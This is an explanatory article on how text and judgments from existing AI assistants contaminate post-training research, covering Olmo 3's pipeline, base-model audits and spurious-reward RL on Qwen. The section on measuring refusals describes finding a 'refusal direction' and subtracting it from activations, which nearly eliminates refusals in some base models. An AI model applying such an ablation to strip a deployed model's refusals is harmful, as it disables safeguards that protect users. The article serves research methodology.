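# How existing AI assistants contaminate research on post-training, and how to run clean experiments

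## What counts as contamination by existing assistants, and when it matters

Post-training turns a language model that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Researchers study it by changing a training method and measuring how the finished model behaves. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, existing assistants have become part of these experiments. New models train on web pages that contain assistants' conversations. Developers use assistants to write example answers and to grade other models' answers, and many studies start from a finished chat model because one is easy to download. If the resulting model is polite, cautious and well organised, researchers may credit the training method with traits that came from an older assistant.

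An experiment is contaminated, in this sense, when input from existing assistants changes its result but the researchers credit the result to their method. Assistant input alone is not contamination. For example, if a team trains a small model on a large model's answers and reports that copying the large model helped, it has described its experiment correctly.

### From text predictor to assistant

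Training has five main stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient running example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) document all five and release the data.

In pretraining, a model reads a large body of text and adjusts its parameters to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters, trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text comes before. It has learned facts, languages, patterns of reasoning and how to imitate many kinds of speakers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likens it to an author who has to model the characters in a story. Even a base model can act as a rough assistant. The paper describes an earlier setup in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful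 Assistant before the user's request, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but switches to a smaller, selected mix of data, which often includes instruction data, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025). The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller dataset than the phase before it and a larger one than the phase after. Midtraining improves chosen skills such as mathematics and code. It can also accustom a model to answering questions before it is post-trained as an assistant.

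Post-training proper usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model trains on prompts with example answers and learns to reproduce those answers, which sets its format, tone and default manner. Next comes preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one labeled "better". The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. This changes how likely the model is to give each of the answers it can already produce.

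In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes a group of completions to each prompt, a program checks each one, and the update favours those that beat the group's average. Ettinger and colleagues compute the advantage of completion i, in a group of G, as its reward minus the group mean:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

If two of eight completions for a prompt pass (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25, so each passing completion gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. RLVR therefore makes successful behaviour more frequent, but it needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes.

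The stages of post-training don't affect every measure in the same way. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo scored 12.7 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after SFT, 35.2 after DPO and 67.8 after reinforcement learning. Its safety scores after the same stages were 92.1, 88.9 and 89.5. The model was therefore already safe by this measure at the end of SFT, but these scores don't show how much of that safety came from the base model.

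### Five entry points for existing assistants

All five entry points occur in Olmo 3. That is no special fault of Olmo 3, whose makers happen to have written everything down.

Researchers have the least control over contamination that enters through pretraining text. Web pages from after 2022 contain assistants' answers, some quoted and some passed off as human writing. Bill Yuchen Lin noticed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B often generates text naming OpenAI as its maker. Filtering is a less obvious source of influence. Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to score the quality of web pages, and its examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, as well as human explanations from the Reddit forum ELI5. Their sampling scheme repeats the highest-scoring pages up to seven times and drops the lowest-scoring ones, so a page written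 by a person can be repeated more often because it resembles a chatbot's answer.

Outsiders can seldom check any of this, because many developers release a model's parameters but not its training text. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) draws this distinction between open weights and open data.

Developers deliberately include assistant-written text in midtraining. By token count, about 14 percent of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining mix is instruction data and thinking traces, the step-by-step reasoning that some models write out before an answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of the traces, and other chat models rewrote mathematics pages and turned Reddit threads into quiz questions. Some instruction data doesn't come from an assistant. Flan, which makes up 5 percent of the mix, consists of templates around existing benchmark items. In a test on an earlier version of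 the mix, including the instructions and traces raised the base model's mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, before any post-training. The team also removed the special markers that normally frame a chat, because models trained on them printed them in their output, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to zero. The finished base model has therefore trained on more than a billion tokens of an assistant's SFT data, without formatting that would reveal it.

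At the SFT stage, contamination enters through a teacher model, whose completions serve as the training examples. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length, many answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, the team replaced completions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. The team also filtered out examples that mentioned other developers or whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", which is decent evidence that training on a teacher's completions transfers more than skill. Habits of structure, caution and emphasis are much harder to filter out than names and topics.

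Researchers use judge models wherever they need to decide which answer is better, in both training and evaluation. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for some of Olmo 3's preference pairs. For other pairs, the team used no judge and always labeled the answer from Qwen3 32B as better than the one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. In reinforcement learning, programs checked some of the answers, but about a fifth of the prompts for Olmo 3 Think were general chat, and Qwen3 32B scored each answer to those prompts between 0 and 1.

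Contamination enters most directly when an experiment starts from a chat model. Many small experiments fine-tune a downloaded assistant and describe the outcome as the effect of the fine-tuning. The same problem can occur within a single project. SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think model after that model's own SFT. This choice raised the average score of an intermediate 7-billion-parameter version from 44.5 to 47.8. Someone who assumed that the Instruct SFT started from a base model would overlook the influence of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, whose answers had already shaped the starting weights.

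### A definition by comparison

Write the behaviour that an experiment measures, such as a refusal rate or a test score, as Y(m, b, d, j). Here m is the training method, b the base model or other starting point, d the author of the training examples, and j the judge that labels or scores answers. Pretraining text, midtraining data and a chat model used as the starting point all act through b; a teacher acts through d. For a new method m1 and a comparison m0, which may be no training at all, the method's effect is

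E(b, d, j) = Y(m1, b, d, j) − Y(m0, b, d, j)

Let b\*, d\* and j\* be counterparts of b, d and j that are free of assistant input. Contamination matters when substituting a counterpart changes the difference, for example when E(b\*, d, j) departs from E(b, d, j) by more than the noise between repeated runs.

The definition is deliberately narrow because an assistant's input distorts a result only when it interacts with the method under study. Suppose a judge favors long answers and adds two points to every score under both methods. The two points cancel when one method's score is subtracted from the other's, so the measured effect is still correct. If one method produces longer answers than the other, only that method gets the bonus, and the measured effect is wrong. A long list of assistant inputs is therefore a reason to check an experiment, but it doesn't prove that the conclusion is wrong.

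In a hypothetical example, two studies each train a model to refuse harmful requests, and both report a final refusal rate of 90 percent. Before training, the base model refused 70 percent of the requests in one study and 5 percent in the other.

| Invented study | Refusals before training | Refusals after training | Added by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| B | 5% | 90% | 85 points |

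With m0 as no training, the effect is 20 points in study A and 85 in study B. A reader who sees only the final refusal rates, 90 percent in both studies, would call the results a replication. The effects also differ when measured in odds, so the gap is not just a result of study A having only 30 points to gain. The odds of refusal rise from 2.3 to 9 in study A, a factor of about 4, and from 0.05 to 9 in study B, a factor of about 170. The example does not show why study A started at 70 percent. The two base models differ in size, filtering and much else, so attributing the gap to older assistants requires a comparison in which only the assistant text changes.

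A result from Ettinger and colleagues shows how the definition applies in practice. They started with an SFT checkpoint whose average score was 70.3 and used the Qwen3 pairs described above. Further SFT on the better answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. DPO therefore beat SFT by 8.4 points with the same starting model and source of answers. They conjecture that Qwen3 32B's answers were weaker than what the checkpoint had already learned from, so copying them could only make it worse. But if that is right, the 8.4-point gap depends on b. A starting model that had never imitated QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1 might well gain from the same answers, and the gap could shrink or even reverse. The finding is good guidance for models with Olmo 3's history, but it doesn't settle whether DPO is better than SFT in general.

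### A different problem: benchmark contamination

Benchmark contamination means that test questions or their answers appear in the training data. It can occur without contamination by existing assistants, as when a human posts an exam with its solutions. The reverse is also possible, since a reasoning trace by GPT-4.1 on a fresh problem can pass every check for leaked test items and still be written in GPT-4.1's manner. The two problems also need different remedies. For midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues built a tool that searches for word sequences shared with test sets. It found complete leakage of GSM8K, although the model trained on the cleaned data scored higher on that test. Such a tool does not check who wrote the remaining text.

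### Two research questions

How clean an experiment has to be depends on its claim. To show that a method can create a trait, which is a causal claim, researchers need a starting model without the trait, and examples and labels that do not supply it. Marks and colleagues argue that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. They suggest that if developers did not shape emotional expression in post-training, the model would probably mimic what is common in pretraining text, especially the expressions of earlier assistants. If they are right, a short training run on a recent base model may only elicit a character the model had already learned. One way to avoid this is to use a vintage model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen year. The post-training data must also be clean, because if a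 vintage model is trained on refusals by GPT-4.1, the experiment shows only that SFT can copy refusals, which was already known.

Developers want to know whether a method helps on today's models, and the contaminated base model is often the right one for testing that. A company choosing between two forms of preference training for a model pretrained on a 2025 web crawl would learn little from testing them on a model trained without any assistant text. It still has to keep d and j the same for both methods. For example, comparing the SFT recipes of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 Instruct would also compare GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with GPT-4.1 as teachers, which is a flaw whatever the research question. Where nobody can supply clean inputs, a factorial design, which tests each method with each set of inputs, can at least measure how far method and inputs interact.

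Some studies fall between the two questions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether descriptions of AI behaviour in pretraining text alter the eventual assistant, so the base model is the treatment. Its models go through Olmo 3's SFT stage, with 2.1 million examples, and DPO stage, with 150 thousand pairs, but not RLVR. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, the assistant behaved worse after more text about badly behaved AI and better after more text about well-behaved AI. Existing assistants wrote much of the post-training data, so they influenced all the finished models, but the source of that data stays the same while the base model varies. The direction of the change can therefore be attributed to the pretraining text. The size of the change might differ with human-written examples, because the assistant-written ones could partly mask the effect of pretraining or amplify it.

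## Checking what a base model has already learned from assistants

Before attributing a trait to a training method, a team has to know whether the base model already had it. To check, the team reads the developer's documentation, searches the training corpus if it is public, samples answers with and without a chat template, asks the model who made it, measures how often it refuses, and compares the probabilities that it and an older model assign to stock assistant phrases.

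Only documentation and corpus searches can trace a trait to its source. The other steps measure the trait, which is enough for a baseline but doesn't show whether it came from assistants. A base model could also have learned to answer questions politely and turn down requests from text that people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

### Reading the documentation

The auditor checks both pretraining and midtraining for instruction data, text written by other models, and filtering by models. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the best-known case. According to the Qwen2 technical report, earlier Qwen models filtered the pretraining text and wrote some of it, and the developers added instruction data covering many tasks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists the original Qwen of 2023, Olmo 1.7 and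 MAP Neo as models whose pretraining explicitly included instruction data. Qwen "base" models have therefore never been safe substitutes for a model trained on raw web text.

Much of this material now enters during midtraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the midtraining pool for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, held 17.0 billion tokens of Flan instruction data. The developers drew mixes of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens from that pool and repeated Flan twice in the largest, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues give more detail than most developers and break the reasoning traces down by source. Traces from QwQ make up 1.87 percent of the mix, those from Llama Nemotron 1.25 percent and those from Gemini 0.25 percent.

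Developers differ in whether they keep assistant-written text out of pretraining. In his talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), head of pretraining at Arcee AI, points to three categories labeled as SFT data in the pretraining mix of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. He also says that MAI-Thinking-1's developers excluded synthetic data and filtered other models' outputs from their web scrapes. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that coding models such as GLM-5 and Composer 2 go through hundreds of billions of tokens of midtraining on long, agentic data, though that figure does not measure how much of the text assistants wrote. The paper's own recipe consists mostly of ordinary software-engineering data, with a limited share of traces from AI agents.

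If the documentation lists instruction data, the model was trained on it. This doesn't establish that an assistant wrote the data (no assistant wrote Flan, for example) or that the data changed the behaviour under study. Documentation that lists no instruction data is only weak evidence that there was none, since the developer may not have mentioned it.

### Searching the corpus

Where the corpus is open, the auditor can count phrases that assistants use and people rarely do. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) reports such counts, per billion tokens, for four collections of text. The Pile was assembled before assistant transcripts were common. Dolma v1.7 is a later corpus that contains such transcripts and approximates OLMo 2's pretraining data. The other two are the SFT and preference data for OLMo 2.

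| Phrase | Pile | Dolma v1.7 | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Dolma holds about 2.6 trillion tokens, so its rate for "as an AI language model" implies roughly 730 occurrences. The SFT data is about 4,000 times smaller but contains more than twice as many. A base model's training on Dolma could have included the phrase hundreds of times, but only about once every 3.6 billion tokens on average.

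A search hit shows that the phrase was available to learn from, but not who wrote the document containing it. A journalist's article quoting ChatGPT and a pasted chat log both count as hits. Searching for exact phrases also misses nearly everything an assistant writes, since most of its answers never mention AI.

For a broader measure, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran two AI detectors, one of them on English pages only, on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies much pretraining text. The pages came from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers corrected for the detectors' errors with a statistical model that estimates false alarms partly from crawls made before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text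 that a language model had written or edited (95 percent credible interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

The figure was 27.5 percent for pages on the least connected domains, such as those of small businesses and clubs, and 11.6 percent for pages on the most connected ones. A developer who favours well-connected domains would therefore collect a smaller share of AI text than the average.

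This is the best available estimate of how much AI text a new crawl brings in, but it doesn't measure how much of that text is assistant conversations. A hair salon's page that a chatbot has polished counts in full, though a model learns little from it about how an assistant refuses or describes itself. The estimates for 2019 also range from 0.8 to 4.9 percent depending on the group of domains, which suggests that some false positives remain after the correction. The estimate also counts pages before any developer has filtered them, so an auditor studying a particular model still has to search that model's corpus.

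### Sampling with and without a chat template

A chat template is the fixed set of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. Training only on running text doesn't teach a model to treat a bare question as a request. The model may answer, but it may also add more questions, as in an exam paper.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 questions from the MATH dataset, with no template and with two different templates. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output was in the form of an answer, right or wrong. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every question without one.

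Their accuracy followed the same pattern. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2 with the bare question, 26.5 with Qwen's own template and 23.8 after four worked examples, the traditional way to prompt a base model. Qwen's developers had used a chat model's question-and-answer data in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect that they joined each question directly to its answer, which would make a bare question the prompt most like the training data. The data is undisclosed, so this is unconfirmed, but it fits the documentation. It matters for other research too, because most attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on base models started from Qwen2.5.

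Users have noticed the same thing informally. In the forum thread *Are Qwen models pretrained or continuously pretrained?*, opened by djstrong, one participant said Qwen base models score about 40 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where he expected about 15 from a base model. A sample in the thread begins with "What is love?", turns into a multiple-choice exercise and then starts a new exchange between a human and an assistant. This is hard to explain unless the model was trained on instruction data. According to the thread, the model's files also include a chat template, but this is much weaker evidence because a developer may ship the same files with the base and chat versions.

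DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without a template, and Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure base model". The test supports only the narrower claim that this model does not treat a bare question as a cue to answer. An assistant persona could still appear in another format. Šekrst measured the effect of the template on the Instruct version of OLMo 2 1B, which certainly has such a persona. The model referred to itself as an AI in 33.8 percent of its continuations with the template and 5.2 percent without it. An auditor who samples only bare prompts could therefore miss most of what a model has learned from assistants.

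Too much prompting has the opposite fault. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) introduced URIAL, a prompt that combines a system prompt with three example exchanges and is used on base models without changing their weights. On a test set of 1,000 instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat their fine-tuned versions, including Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat. The idea for URIAL came from an earlier comparison of chat models with their base versions. The researchers had Llama 2's chat version write answers and checked how the base version ranked each token. The base version ranked the chat version's token first 77.7 percent of the time and in the top three 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, "However", and words of apology or refusal.

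The assistant style in URIAL's answers came from the prompt, so it isn't evidence that the assistant was in the base model all along. Lin and colleagues wrote in the prompt that the model is a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. They modelled the example answers on the kind that people like from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the examples open warmly, list their points and close with a summary. The base model supplied knowledge and the ability to stay in character. Llama 2's pretraining data also ends around September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so success with URIAL can't by itself be a sign of contamination.

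*The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports this with evidence from model internals. It finds the direction that corresponds to the assistant persona in the internal activations of two chat models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then pushes the matching base models along that direction as they complete sentences describing themselves. The completions tend to describe helpful kinds of people, and the association with being an AI seems to form mostly in post-training. A base model that sounds helpful may therefore be imitating a helpful person, such as a librarian, rather than an AI assistant.

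### Asking the model who made it

The report that Llama 3 8B named OpenAI as its maker came from Lin's public demo of URIAL. URIAL's prompt describes the model as an AI assistant, so the model only had to fill in a company. It could have learned which one to name from ordinary articles about ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a study of such mistakes, says they typically come from general training data that mentions popular services and other models. This explanation fits the cases collected in *STEMMA* (2026), where models that claimed another maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the companies people write about most.

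In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat a model's false claims about its identity as a sign of distillation, meaning training on another model's outputs. They searched automatically for prompts that make a model misstate its identity, and counted how often it claimed to be another known system.

| Model | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
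| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show more distillation than their instruct versions. This seems unlikely to be literally true, since each instruct version starts from the base model's weights and so has been trained on everything the base model was. More likely, post-training taught the instruct versions their correct names, which hides the older association. The search also looks for prompts that elicit false claims, so the percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

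A false claim of origin is good evidence that the model has read about a particular assistant and connects the role of AI assistant with that name. It doesn't show whether the model read about ChatGPT or trained on ChatGPT's answers. The auditor should therefore ask about the model's origin many times, under several framings, including some that don't mention AI. If the model names OpenAI even when the prompt doesn't suggest that it is a machine, instruction data becomes the likelier explanation. A correct answer from a chat model is not evidence against contamination.

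### Measuring refusals

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, although many researchers used to assume that models learn to refuse only in fine-tuning. In 2024, interpretability researchers put 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted an output as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the requests, compared with 90 percent for the corresponding chat models.

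The team then asked whether base and chat models refuse by the same internal mechanism. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as its "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the base models' activations raised refusals of harmful requests above 88 percent, and also made the models refuse harmless ones. To remove the direction, the team subtracted from each activation vector c the part that lies along it:

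c′ = c − (c · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. In the Qwen and Gemma base models this almost eliminated refusals. Directions taken from the chat models worked in the base models too, so for these two families fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

Both models postdate ChatGPT, so LLaMA 1 is a useful comparison because its web scrapes all predate November 2022. The rest of its data, such as books and code, is a small share that is unlikely to contain ChatGPT's refusals. It still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and many were what the team calls incompetent refusals, in which the model claims not to understand or not to be able to help. Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, wrote long moral explanations instead. Removing the refusal direction did not stop the LLaMA 1 base model from refusing,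 so the finding of a shared mechanism does not extend to it. The team acknowledged that ChatGPT text might explain the difference between LLaMA 1 and the newer models, but LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, and developers had changed much else by 2024. For instance, Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe material out of its pretraining text, which could have left a refusal as the most likely continuation.

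In an informal check, Pythia 12B, a model trained on the Pile, refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt used plain labels for user and assistant. When the prompt first described a helpful, detailed and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, again often incompetently. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the Pile. A model that has had almost no contact with modern assistants can therefore reach a refusal rate of 100 percent if the prompt describes an assistant and the scoring only looks for opening phrases.

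In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) find the same sensitivity in a current model. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording, and fixed the first few tokens of each response. Depending on the opening, the share of harmful responses to the unsafe requests ranged from about 0.2 to 42.4 percent, and one opening made the model refuse safe requests as well. It therefore makes little sense to report a single refusal rate for a base model. The auditor should report rates for several fixed prompts, include harmless requests, and read a sample of the refusals.

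If a base model refuses requests before training, the method under study did not create refusal from scratch, but the model may not have learned it from an assistant. Long explanations like Vicuna's are better evidence that it did than the refusal rate is.

### Comparing stock phrases with an older model

The last step reads probabilities directly, so the model doesn't have to answer anything. The auditor takes a phrase typical of assistants and a control phrase of ordinary English, and computes the probability of each under the new model and under an older one, such as Pythia. A newer model usually predicts all text better, so the control is essential. The quantity of interest is

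D = log [P_new(phrase) / P_old(phrase)] − log [P_new(control) / P_old(control)]

Suppose the assistant phrase became 100 times more likely and the control phrase 10 times more likely. The excess is then a factor of 10. Each probability should cover the whole phrase, because models split words into tokens differently, so per-token averages are not comparable across models.

Stylistic phrases may be a more sensitive test of what a base model has learned from assistants than phrases in which a model describes itself. "Testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in the model-written English corpus of *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), compared with 7 in the matching human corpus. The phrase is frequent in text from instruction-tuned models from different companies and rare or absent in text from their base models.

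Šekrst ran a test of this kind, measuring the probability that a model would continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings". Šekrst predicted that OLMo 2 1B, unlike Pythia, would have learned this stock phrase from the web, but the probability stayed near zero over four trillion tokens of pretraining and ended at 0.0013. The probability of "access" was 0.96, as one would expect from ordinary sentences about what people don't have. SFT on about 0.65 billion tokens then raised the probability of "feelings" to 0.246.

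The base model had learned something about chatbots, though. Of the 765 continuations in which it wrote as an AI in the first person, 74 percent came from a prompt that asked for a story about a chatbot. It could write as a chatbot without doing so by default. This is the best evidence that a modest amount of assistant text on the web doesn't necessarily make a base model write like an assistant. But the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and their corpus had far less AI text than a 2026 crawl, so this result isn't a good reason to assume the same of a larger model with SFT data in its pretraining mix.

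Wang and colleagues tested the effect of midtraining data experimentally. They had noticed that "Okay" opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining data, and that supplying it as the opening, after a period and a line break, raised the base model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 42 to 78 percent. To check whether the data was responsible, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mix and trained the model again from the same checkpoint. Opening with "Chicken" then gave a score of 37.2 percent, up from 2.4 percent with the unedited data. The probability of "Okay" as an opening fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005.

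So a raised probability for a stock opening can be a trace of midtraining data. But when the researchers supplied "Okay", it still worked as well as "Chicken" did, probably because "Okay" had already helped before midtraining. A low probability therefore shows that a model seldom starts a behaviour unprompted, but supplying a single token may still trigger it. A high D can also arise because people write differently after 2022 and quote chatbots. It is strong evidence that a model has learned from assistants if there is also a documented source of assistant text, but only suggestive on its own.

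### What hidden practice does to benchmark scores

All six steps examine one model at a time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked instead at 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, whose technical reports mention no fine-tuning. They asked whether newer models score higher for the same amount of computation in pretraining, and fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

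Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c_e is the point at which a model starts to do better than chance, r is the accuracy of guessing, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage in accuracy. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test, which is not statistically significant. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

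The dates alone would not prove this, since newer models differ in many ways. So the researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models on the practice material, which produced gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points, similar to the real ones. Fine-tuning all the models closed those gaps too. Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage in the usual format, in which the model picks the most likely continuation. The advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, because the newer models were better at that format.

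The paper's term for this is "training on the test task", which covers more than contamination by assistants, because exam questions written by people would have the same effect. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and developers now openly describe much of what researchers had to infer then. The result is still a reason to distrust the label "base model" in any comparison of scores, and giving every model the same practice is a sound correction there. It is the wrong correction for a study of where a trait comes from, because fine-tuning every model on the same refusals, for example, would make their refusal rates comparable by teaching all of them to refuse.

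## How the choice of base model changed findings about reinforcement learning

In 2025 several groups reported that reinforcement learning improved models' performance in math even when the rewards gave little or no information about which answers were right. Most of these results came from Qwen models, and many didn't hold for other model families. This is the best measured case of researchers crediting a training method with something that came from the base model.

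This case resembles contamination by assistants but is not an example of it. The suspected causes are benchmark text and reasoning habits that Qwen models picked up from undisclosed training data. Qwen's pretraining did include instruction data, but nobody has shown that an assistant wrote the material responsible. In both cases, the starting model changes the measured effect of a method, and researchers mistakenly attribute that effect to the method alone.

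### How RLVR changes a model

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. It computes each completion's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the completion's reward, as Olmo 3's training does, but the standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then raises the probability of every token in completions with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. Clipping limits how far the update can move any token's probability in one round.

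For each token, the algorithm maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clip() holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once ρ passes 1.2, and a negative one stops lowering it once ρ falls below 0.8.

If a coin toss replaced the program that checks the answers, it would reward completions at random. When 12 of the 16 completions in a group are correct, most of the rewarded ones will be correct, but so will most of the unrewarded ones. Over many tosses, the pushes toward and away from correct answers cancel out, so one would expect the model to drift without getting better.

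### What random rewards did to Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, with five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4 percent before training.

| Reward | Condition for a reward of 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answer matches the known one | 29.1 |
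| Majority vote | Answer matches the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Completion contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

In one model family, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Random rewards did little for other families. OLMo 2 7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly gained little or got worse with random and incorrect rewards.

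Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that need hardly any correct labels. One trains on majority votes over the test questions, and the other trains on a single worked problem. Both methods did about as well as training on correct rewards on Qwen models, but with few exceptions they failed on Llama and OLMo 2. A team that had developed either method on Llama would probably have concluded that it doesn't work.

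Part of Qwen's gain comes from a low starting score. The 49.4 percent was measured with Qwen's official system prompt, and Liu and colleagues had already found that Qwen2.5-Math does much better with a bare question than with its own template. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the training in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found that much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to the score it had without a template before training. In a critique of several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the reported baselines with official and standardized scores, and reasonably argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training. But a low baseline explains only why there was room for easy improvement, not why random rewards improved the model.

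### Memorized benchmark problems

One explanation is that Qwen was trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.60 percent of the problems, compared with 3.80 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data.

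To test whether memorization also explains the gains, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems of five and ten steps, which no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and held back 300 for validation. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

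Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorization is the main cause, but their clean benchmark differs from MATH-500 in other ways too. Its problems are bare expressions whose answers have many decimal places. The model almost never got these answers exactly right, so the researchers replaced the usual reward of 1 or 0 with a graded reward based on how close the answer was. If Qwen's gains on MATH-500 depended on habits for solving word problems, they could disappear on this benchmark even without memorization.

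The 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME allow a closer comparison. Given 60 percent of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20 percent of the AIME 2024 problems and none from AIME 2025. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition, while all the rewards except the correct ones changed the 2025 score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This difference would be expected if the model had memorized 2024 problems. However, each edition has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain is about three problems.

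The completion test can also miss near-copies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that training data that keeps a benchmark problem's wording but changes its numbers could make random rewards appear to work, though it says such contamination is difficult to prove. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in common benchmark problems change. This is consistent with training on such variants, but a model that could solve the problems would also stay accurate.

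### A habit of writing code

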